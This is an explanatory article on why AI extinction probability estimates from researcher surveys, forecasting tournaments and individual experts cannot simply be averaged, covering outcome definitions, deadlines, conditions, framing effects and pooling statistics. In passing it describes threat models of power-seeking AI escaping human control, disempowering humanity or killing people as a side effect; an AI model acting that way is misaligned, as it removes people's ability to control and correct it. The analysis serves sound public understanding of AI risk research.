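# Why AI extinction probabilities from different surveys cannot simply be averaged

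## What do the published figures for AI extinction risk say?

Estimates of AI extinction risk are probabilities that artificial intelligence will kill all or nearly all humans. They come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and individuals who work on AI or write about it. People in the field often call these figures p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Many also use the term for any disastrous outcome, including disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but may survive. Published figures range from a fraction of one percent to near certainty. Journalists and campaigners often print them in a single list, and some readers average them, although the people who gave them were mostly answering different questions.

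### The statements of September 2026

The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), backed Coxon and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Although these were colleagues agreeing with one another in the course of one evening, they named three different deadlines and two different outcomes, and only Hubinger gave a probability.

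Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios. Its article, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, listed Hubinger's figure alongside those of Elon Musk, the Nobel-winning neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Hinton's figure was for extinction, while Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, added a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 from various AI risks, including false information. Scribner warned readers that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, put Hubinger's figure next to a table of p(doom)s from five well-known people and the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament.

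Some details changed in the retelling. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which is nearer to Coxon's. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This is disempowerment, and although Christiano thought most people could die if it happened, that is still a different claim from the headline's claim of extinction. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), relaying the BBC, kept the important qualification that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

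### Three figures and three questions

The campaign group PauseAI keeps a list of p(doom)s, with entries for named individuals, machine learning researchers as a group, and a panel of superforecasters. The group admits that definitions differ and that the time horizon is often missing, which it says makes comparison "a bit difficult". A closer look at two of the older figures that circulate in this way shows how difficult it is.

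The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which the median (middle) answer to a question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 participants, including specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments on short-run questions. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), citing *The Economist*, gives the tournament's threshold for extinction as fewer than 5,000 human survivors.

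| Figure | Who gave it, and when | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 |
| 0.38% (median) | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 humans survive, owing to AI | 2100 |
| 5% (median) | 1,321 AI researchers in ESPAI, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |

The events in the table get broader from top to bottom. If AI has killed everyone by 2036, then fewer than 5,000 people are alive in 2100, and a world with so few survivors would more or less count as extinction or severe disempowerment at some time. A consistent person who answered all three questions would therefore give probabilities that stay level or rise from row to row. The published figures fall and then rise, so at least some of the people who gave them must disagree about the future.

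It is hard to tell from these figures how much the people who gave them disagree. Someone could consistently accept both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% if they thought that a lasting loss of control was much likelier than mass death, or that most of the danger lay after 2100. Differences between the questions may therefore explain a lot of the gap between the two groups, or only a little. They cannot explain the gap between Hubinger and the median superforecaster, because Hubinger gave more than 26 times the probability to a narrower event. However, four years of fast AI progress separate those two answers, and it is unclear from the 2022 figure what the same superforecasters would answer now. The mean of the three figures is about 5.1%, but it is hard to say which event that probability would describe.

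Nearly any two published figures are hard to compare, because surveys can differ in five ways. The outcome may be the death of every human, a population below some threshold, or a loss of control that leaves billions alive. The deadline may be ten years away, at the end of the century or absent, and some questions add a condition, such as the assumption that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will one day exist. Different wordings can produce different answers about the same event, which researchers call a framing effect. A box for a percentage tends to produce whole numbers, while a form that reads "1 in ..." makes one in a million as easy to enter as one in ten. Respondents differ in expertise, forecasting record and willingness to reply. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

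### A degree of belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who gives an event 10% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking. Other people may give the same event 1% or 40% without anyone having made an arithmetic mistake.

A measured frequency comes from counting past cases. Shendruk gives the example of the chance of dying in a plane crash, which analysts can calculate from more than a century of aviation records. Analysts who use the same records and the same method will get the same result. There are no past AI extinctions to count, so people estimating that risk each have to decide how much weight to put on arguments, analogies and trends, and they may reach different figures even if they know the same things about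 AI.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the chance of rain tomorrow, which Shendruk also cites, is a belief about a one-time event too, although physics and long records constrain it. But forecasters make these predictions every day, so anyone can collect the days with a 30% forecast and check whether it rained on about three in ten of them. Forecasters call this agreement between forecasts and outcomes calibration. A single 30% forecast cannot pass or fail this test, because it is compatible with both rain and sunshine.

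Waiting to see whether extinction happens is of little use for judging forecasts of it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, dealt with vague prophecies by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that when the forecast is the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Nobody would be left to judge the forecast if extinction happened, and survival would barely test it. Suppose one person put the probability of extinction within a decade at 10%, another put it at 1%, and the decade passed safely. They had given that outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%, so a judge who initially trusted both equally should now favour the more optimistic one by only about 52 to 48.

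### Median, mean, odds and pooling

A survey collects many estimates of the risk, but a headline reports one number, usually the median or the mean. Suppose five people answer the same question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is 5%. The answers add up to 80, and dividing by five gives a mean of 16%, which is higher than four of the five answers. The 60% answer contributes 12 of those 16 points. If it were 90% instead, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%.

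Changing an answer at the low end barely affects the mean. If the person who said 1% switched to one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller, the mean would fall only from 16% to 15.8%. Probabilities can't go below zero, so answers that cluster near the bottom of the scale can spread much further up than down. Statisticians call a set of answers with such a long tail on one side skewed.

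For the ESPAI question in the table, Grace and colleagues reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The median and mean both correctly summarise the same 1,321 replies, but a reader who saw 5% in one article and 16% in another might well conclude that researchers had changed their minds. Reporters also confuse the two. IFLScience, for example, gave 5% as the "mean prediction".

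The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% is even odds, 10% is 1 to 9, 5% is 1 to 19, and 0.38% is about 1 to 262. Differences between small probabilities are easier to see in odds than in percentages. The respondent who went from 1% to one in a million moved by less than one percentage point, but the odds shrank by a factor of about ten thousand.

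Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. Some pooling rules take the mean or the median, and others work on the odds. Different rules can give very different results from the same answers, as they do with the five invented ones. Each rule makes sense only if everyone was giving a probability for the same event.

### The charge of false authority

Coverage in September 2026 revived an old complaint that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Shendruk put it most bluntly, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" that rests on the speaker's reputation because there are no data to support it. Shendruk cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, pooling the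 estimates would only combine many baseless numbers into one.

Some of those who supply the figures describe them as guesses. Hinton told CNN, as Scribner reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and told the BBC, in Harford's account, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Grace and colleagues call their respondents' answers educated guesses and point out that the respondents are experts in AI research with no known skill at forecasting. The public may not hear these caveats. Axios observed that people inside a lab can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public hears it roughly as passengers would hear a one-in-ten chance of disaster from the head of safety at Boeing.

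People often raise a separate objection alongside this one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who say that speculation about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. This objection would stand even if the probabilities were accurate.

A numerical estimate is informative even though, as people who question its authority rightly say, nobody has measured the risk. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in a billion. Hubinger's "more than 10%" rules out one in a billion, so a reader who thinks it far too high has a specific claim to dispute.

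Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replies more broadly in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is no alternative to guessing. A government implicitly guesses at a technology's benefits and harms whether it rushes the technology or regulates it with care. Refusing to give a number leaves that guess in place but prevents others from inspecting it. Grace thinks that the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, for example, calls any guess at p(doom) a wild one, by Scribner's account, but then ranks it as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranking is also an estimate, though it is harder to hold anyone to it than to a number.

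Grace has another argument, which does not depend on the forecasts being accurate. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed otherwise. A survey median is based on data about what researchers believe, subject to the usual doubts about who replied, but there is no track record to support inferring the size of the risk from those beliefs.

None of this justifies relying on the exact numbers, and Grace does not claim that it does. The *FAQ* describes the forecasts as rough estimates, which should more often prompt urgent further analysis than action on the precise figures. Making a guess explicit also helps only if readers know what the guess is about. Grace concedes that ESPAI is weak here, because it is unclear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction and how much on disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes.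 Some respondents named other outcomes in written comments, which Grace takes as a sign that extinction's share may be low.

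## Do the surveys ask about the same event?

Estimates of AI risk cover at least five kinds of outcome, including ESPAI's combination of extinction and disempowerment. The table below gives nine estimates, each with its event, deadline and condition. The XPT figures and the definition behind Toby Ord's estimate come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ord, a philosopher, published his estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Carlsmith (2021) derived a figure from six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study of the danger that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. The safety leaders in the table are 59 prominent people in AI safety and existential risk who answered a survey in February 2026.

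The XPT's follow-up survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply as such systems would. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition | Who answered | Figure |
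|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | None | One researcher | Above 10% |
| XPT extinction, 2022 | AI causes human extinction or reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters; 29 AI experts | 0.38%; 3% |
| XPT follow-up survey | Human extinction, with no cause or threshold given | 2100 | AGI has arisen by 2070 | 78 superforecasters; 23 AI experts | 1%; 6% |
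| ESPAI, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, with no cause given | 2100 | None | 59 leaders | 25% |
| ESPAI, 2023, long-run impact | "Extremely bad" impact on humanity, with extinction as the example | None | HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 AI researchers | 5% |
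| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe after power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 2070 | None | One philosopher | About 5%; above 10% since 2022 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | None | One philosopher | 10% |
| XPT catastrophe, 2022 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters; 30 AI experts | 2.13%; 12% |

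The group figures are medians. No two rows have the same event, deadline and condition, so comparing any two requires some adjustment.

The cause can differ as well. The safety leaders' question does not mention AI, although the survey was largely about AI and most respondents presumably had it in mind. At least one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The leaders were not asked how much of their 25% came from AI. Ord put the total existential risk over a century at one in six and AI's part of it at one in ten, or 60% of the total. If the leaders divided their risk in the same way, AI would account for about 15 of their 25 percentage points.

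### Which outcomes contain which

One outcome contains another if the second cannot happen without the first. If both have the same deadline and condition, a consistent person never gives the contained outcome a higher probability than the outcome that contains it.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in the table. The XPT organisers widened it slightly by counting a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Other thresholds are far wider. Hadshar lists, for comparison, extinction estimates that include 1.9% from the forecasting site Metaculus for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 95%, which could leave nearly 400 million of eight billion people alive.

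"Extinction or disempowerment" also covers worlds in which billions of people survive. Respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as disempowerment, so the safety leaders did not all estimate the same event, even though they read the same question. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even now.

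Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also a civilisation that never recovers from a collapse or one that stays under a brutal human regime permanently. AI need not be in control in either of the last two cases. The disempowerment of humanity usually falls under this definition, but does not have to. Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, and does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

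It is also unclear how large a loss must be to count. Ord leaves the threshold vague but says most of the potential must be gone. A 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk used the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" for the value of the future. One respondent pointed out that this could describe either a destroyed world or a future far better than the present that could have been better still. That person tried to answer somewhere between the two readings, and would have given a lower number for the destroyed world alone.

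Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop their AI systems, overlaps with all these outcomes, but each could also happen without it. Someone could cause extinction, for example, by deliberately using an obedient AI to design a weapon. Loss of control may also be brief or local. Carlsmith separates AI systems that seek power and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems that go on to disempower nearly everyone for good. The probability of the first event comes to about 14%, and Hadshar lists it with the XPT's figures for the death of a tenth of humanity, even though a trillion dollars of damage need not kill anyone.

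Mass death, which the XPT calls a "catastrophe", means that more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, die within five years. Any extinction that the tournament counts would also involve mass death. For the population to fall from eight billion in 2022 to 5,000 by 2100, even at a steady rate, it would have to shrink by about 60% every five years. Mass death and disempowerment could each happen without the other, since people could lose control without violence, and the survivors of mass death might recover.

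Only extinction therefore has a fixed place in the order. A consistent person could give mass death a higher probability than disempowerment, or the reverse. Comparing the ESPAI median of 5% with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe does not show which group is more worried, even before any adjustment for the deadline.

### How far the outcome moves one panel

The tournament provides a good measure of how much the outcome matters, because nearly the same people estimated both mass death and extinction for the same three deadlines. Hadshar reports these medians:

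| Panel and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe is 5.6 times their probability of extinction, and the experts' is four times. For 2030, the ratios are 100 for superforecasters and 17.5 for experts. Whether a survey asks about catastrophe or extinction therefore makes more difference when the deadline is close, perhaps because it is easier to imagine an AI disaster in the next few years than one that leaves almost nobody alive.

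These differences are nearly as large as the well-known disagreement between the two groups, whose medians for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight, with the experts' being higher. Comparing the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe with the experts' 3% for extinction would make the groups seem to almost agree. The disagreement would look more than thirtyfold if the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction were compared with the experts' 12% for catastrophe.

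The outcome a survey asks about can also change which danger looks greatest. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. In the same tournament, they gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

The participants' written arguments help explain the gap. Many thought it would be extremely hard to kill all but 5,000 people. One team pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to some ten thousand people in isolated tribes who do not depend on the rest of civilisation. Others asked why an AI would spend resources on hunting down people who posed no threat to it. Participants with higher estimates replied that an AI might invent technologies that nobody has thought of, or kill everyone as a side effect. For example, it might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere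 to stop metals from corroding, which would affect even the most remote villages.

This argument about remote populations applies only to extinction. A forecaster who finds it convincing has good reason to consider extinction much less likely than mass death, but it is no reason to think that humanity will keep control of its future. The XPT did not ask about loss of control.

Some panels separate the outcomes less sharply. On Metaculus, the probability of an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 3.99%, only about twice the figure for more than 95%. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose answers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published, gave 5% to superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100, and also 5% to its causing extinction. By contrast, the 16 superforecasters who had best predicted the other participants' answers gave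 1.82% to catastrophe and 0.088% to extinction, a ratio of about 21. No standard factor can therefore convert a figure for mass death into one for extinction, because the ratio depends on how likely each group thinks it is that a disaster on that scale would kill everyone.

### What ESPAI's 5% leaves open

The ESPAI team chose the broader wording because, as Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it wanted to know about scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. The question is reasonable, since a government deciding how to regulate AI would want to prevent both extinction and a catastrophe that left some survivors. But Grace concedes that the broader wording leaves it uncertain how much of the reported probability is for extinction.

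Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, an answer gives only an upper limit on the respondent's probability of extinction. A respondent who answers 5% may put all of it on extinction, or 0.1% on extinction and 4.9% on disempowerment. Besides the written comments, Grace has only an impression that AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction, which isn't enough to estimate how much of the probability belongs to extinction. Grace also suspects that the two halves of the question bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" may make a respondent think of a weapon or a plague, while "disempowerment" may suggest institutions gradually handing their decisions to machines. If so, a headline about "extinction risk" misstates both the event in the question and the causes respondents had in mind.

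ESPAI's other question about the long run asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Because this is close to the median for extinction or disempowerment, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of this probability belongs to extinction or comparable disempowerment rather than milder disasters. Even if that is right, the division between extinction and disempowerment remains as uncertain as before. The means are further apart than the medians, at 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. The definitions alone cannot explain why the first mean is lower, since an extremely bad outcome sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment.

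One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not in itself make the future bad. Treating that person's answer as an extinction estimate would overstate their probability of extinction, perhaps several times over.

### What a deadline does to a probability

An estimate for one deadline becomes an estimate for another only with an assumption about how the risk spreads over time. The simplest assumption is that every year carries the same risk for a world that has survived so far. If the probability of extinction within t years is p, then the probability of surviving those t years is 1 − p. To survive T years, the world has to pass the same test T/t times, so the probability of extinction within T years is

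P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance in the ten years from 2026. There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so T/t is 7.4. The chance of survival is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of extinction by 2100.

Someone who also puts the risk for the next decade at 10% might think that all the danger lies in that decade. They might expect the first AI systems that surpass humans either to escape control or not, and think that if humanity gets through that period, it will have learned how to manage them. The probability by 2100 is then still 10%. If the risk instead halves every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the probability by 2100 is about 19%. If the yearly risk rises over time, the probability is higher than the 54% that a constant risk gives. People can therefore agree about the next ten years and still give very different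 figures for 2100.

The XPT medians can be used to test the assumption of constant risk. The superforecasters gave a 0.0001% probability of extinction by 2030, a period of roughly eight years. At a constant yearly risk, the probability would grow to about 0.001% by 2100, but they gave 0.38%, nearly 400 times as much. The AI experts gave 0.02% by 2030, which at constant risk would grow to about 0.2% by 2100, but they gave 3%.

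Both groups expected most of the risk to come later, but they differed on how the yearly risk would change. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly risk nearly five times as high between 2050 and 2100 as between 2030 and 2050, while the experts' medians imply a somewhat lower yearly risk after 2050 than in the two decades before. These comparisons are rough because the person with the median answer for one date may not have the median answer for another. Even so, a conversion formula that suited one group would give wrong answers for the other.

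A 5% estimate with no deadline, like ESPAI's median, cannot come from a constant yearly risk. Even a risk of one in ten thousand per year passes 50% after about 7,000 years and approaches certainty if it never stops. Anyone who gives 5% for all time must therefore believe that the danger will almost disappear at some point, though it is harder to say how soon. ESPAI's median was also 5% in a randomised version of the question that asked about the next 100 years. In a 2021 survey of 75 researchers on AI risk, the median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% at any time and 5% within 50 years.

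The assumption of a constant yearly risk matters less when deadlines are fairly close together. Under it, Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070 and Ord's 10% by 2120 both become about 8% by 2100. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Carlsmith counted only catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He has also since raised his estimate to more than 10%, which would become about 16% by 2100.

Reports other than Shendruk's also failed to give Hubinger's deadline precisely. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), leaves it out. The summary at the top of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives it as "within the decade", which a reader could take to mean by 2030. A 10% risk over the roughly four years that remained until the end of 2030 is more than twice as high per year as a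 10% risk over ten years.

Converting an estimate from one deadline to another requires a model of how the risk is spread over time. For most people who worry about AI, that depends largely on when they expect advanced AI to arrive, and they may not have given a date.

### If AI arrives, and if nobody makes it safe

An unconditional estimate allows for everything that might happen before the deadline, including the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI. A conditional estimate takes some development for granted. Let A be extinction by 2100 and B the arrival of AGI by 2070, and write P(A|B) for the probability of A if B happens. The two kinds of estimate are related by

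P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B)

Calculating P(A) from P(A|B) also requires the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and the probability of extinction if it does not. Two people might agree that the probability of extinction is 6% if AGI arrives by 2070 and zero if it does not. If one thinks AGI is 90% likely by then and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their unconditional probabilities of extinction are 5.4% and 0.6%.

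The XPT's follow-up survey came close to getting both kinds of estimate from the same people. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% in the tournament and 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. If there were no risk without AGI, these medians would be consistent with a probability of AGI by 2070 of 22.5% for the superforecasters and about a third for the experts. Any risk without AGI would lower these probabilities.

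The two questions also differ in whether they specify a cause. In the tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" and named no cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no assumption about AGI, of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for domain experts of all kinds. These are the same as the two conditional figures.

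Some of the more than fourfold increase that Hadshar describes may therefore come from a broader definition of the outcome rather than from AGI. Many respondents probably understood from context that the question was about AI, and Hadshar warns that the definitions differed slightly. But the formula works only if A means the same event in every term, which may not be true here.

The choice of condition also matters. The follow-up survey had a second version about "transformative AI", defined as AI present in a year when the world economy grew more than 15% above its previous record. Under this condition the experts' median was 3% instead of 6%, while the superforecasters' was still 1%. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' figure tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

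Some published figures are a third party's conversion of the original estimate. Hadshar lists 5.8% by 2070 for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments about AI risk. To get that number from the fund's published values, Hadshar had to assume that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The assumption may be sensible, but in a list of estimates the figure looks like one the fund stated itself.

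The ESPAI question about long-run impact assumes only that HLMI will exist at some point. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047, if science continued without major disruption, and probably thought it much more likely in the very long run. Assuming HLMI should therefore not change their answers much, since a condition makes little difference when it is almost certain to hold.

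Unconditional estimates also go out of date when expectations about AI change. Suppose that in 2022 someone put the chance of extinction at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070 and at zero otherwise, and thought AGI had a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. Their unconditional estimate would have been 0.225%. If recent progress raised their probability of AGI to 90%, that estimate would rise to 0.9%, even if their view of how dangerous AGI is had not changed. In February 2026, 73% of the safety leaders thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2035 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That group's unconditional estimates should now be close to the estimates its members would give if they assumed AGI.

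Some estimates come with a condition about safety instead. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported Hubinger's figure as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's own sentence has no such condition, and adding one changes its meaning. Suppose the risk is 10% without proper safeguards and 1% with them. The overall risk is then 5.5% if there is a 50% chance that developers put the safeguards in place, and 1.9% if there is a 90% chance. Someone who held these beliefs would agree with Maxwell's version of the figure but disagree with Hubinger's.

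The 44 people in the 2021 survey estimated how likely it was that the future would lose much of its value "as a result of" humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and their median was 20%. Because the question did not assume that humanity would do too little, their answers had to include the chance of that neglect as well as the harm it would cause. The risk in a world that neglected safety research could therefore be much higher than 20%.

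## How far does wording move the answer?

Even when two questions specify the same event, deadline and condition, different wording can produce different answers (a framing effect). Comparing published figures is a poor way to measure this effect, since surveys with different wordings nearly always differ in other ways too. ESPAI provides a better test because, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its organisers wrote several versions of some questions and gave each respondent one of them at random to see how much the phrasing mattered.

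### What random assignment rules out

Suppose a survey randomly shows each of its 2,000 respondents one of two wordings. The two groups will contain roughly the same share of optimists, academics and people who have read a lot about AI risk, and they will also be similar in traits that nobody recorded. Both groups receive the same invitation and answer in the same weeks. They may still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce, and it shrinks as the groups grow. If the answers differ by much more than that, the wording is the cause.

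A comparison of two separate surveys has no such protection. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a survey from late 2019 and early 2020 of researchers who had published at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. One of its questions was almost identical to ESPAI's question about long-run impact. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. It had been 5% in the first ESPAI, which drew its respondents from the same two conferences and which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

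The definition of advanced AI is an obvious possible reason for the different answers. Most respondents in 2019 and 2020 read about machines that collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and people may well see more capable machines as more dangerous. But the surveys also differed in respondents and year.

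Zhang and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken part in 2016, showing them the old definition. This group's overall ratings of AI's impact, from extremely good to extremely bad, did not differ significantly from those of the new respondents. This is slight evidence against the definition as the cause. However, only 84 of the earlier participants replied, the researchers did not assign the definitions at random, and the test compared overall ratings rather than the probability of an extremely bad outcome.

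The gap is also smaller in the means. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 7% in Zhang and colleagues' survey and 9% in ESPAI 2023. ESPAI's mean had been 14% about a year earlier, in ESPAI 2022, when the question was the same. Since answers can shift that much without a change in wording, we can't tell what lowered the median to 2% in a different survey.

Much larger gaps are just as hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question. But these people had chosen to attend, picked their answers from ranges, and answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents.

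### Three questions about extinction

Near the end of ESPAI 2023, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About half got the general version, a quarter got a version about control, and a quarter got a version with a deadline. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Version | What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
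|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 5% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 points | 10% |
| 100-year | "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean.

The control version describes one way the event in the general version could happen. If people lose control of advanced AI systems and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, because those systems would not exist without them. AI advances could also cause extinction through deliberate misuse of AI that remains under human control. A consistent respondent would therefore give the control version a probability no higher than that of the general version. The only exception would be a respondent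 who blamed the extinction entirely on the people who failed to control the technology and not at all on the technology, which seems a strained reading.

The answers went the other way, with the mean 3.2 percentage points higher for the control version and the median twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions. But the groups were random samples of the same respondents, so each group would probably have answered much as the other did if given the other's question.

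To judge whether luck could explain the difference, one needs its standard error, which is roughly the size of the difference that chance alone would typically produce. For two groups with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For the general and control versions, this gives √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02), or about 1.2 points. The 3.2-point difference is about 2.7 times as large. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys.

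ESPAI 2022 included the same two versions, with far fewer respondents. The means were 15.7% for the general version and 20.5% for the control version, a gap of 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7. That gap could easily be chance on its own, but it is in the same direction as the other year's. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

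The observed gap may also understate the effect of the wording. If respondents believed that loss of control made up four fifths of the total risk, consistent answers to the control version would have averaged about 13%. The wording would then have added more than six points, rather than the observed three.

The 100-year version had a mean 1.8 points lower than the general version, with a standard error of about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven, so the deadline may have had no effect. A lower mean would be consistent, because adding a deadline narrows the event. The small size of the drop is more surprising. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lay in the next 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

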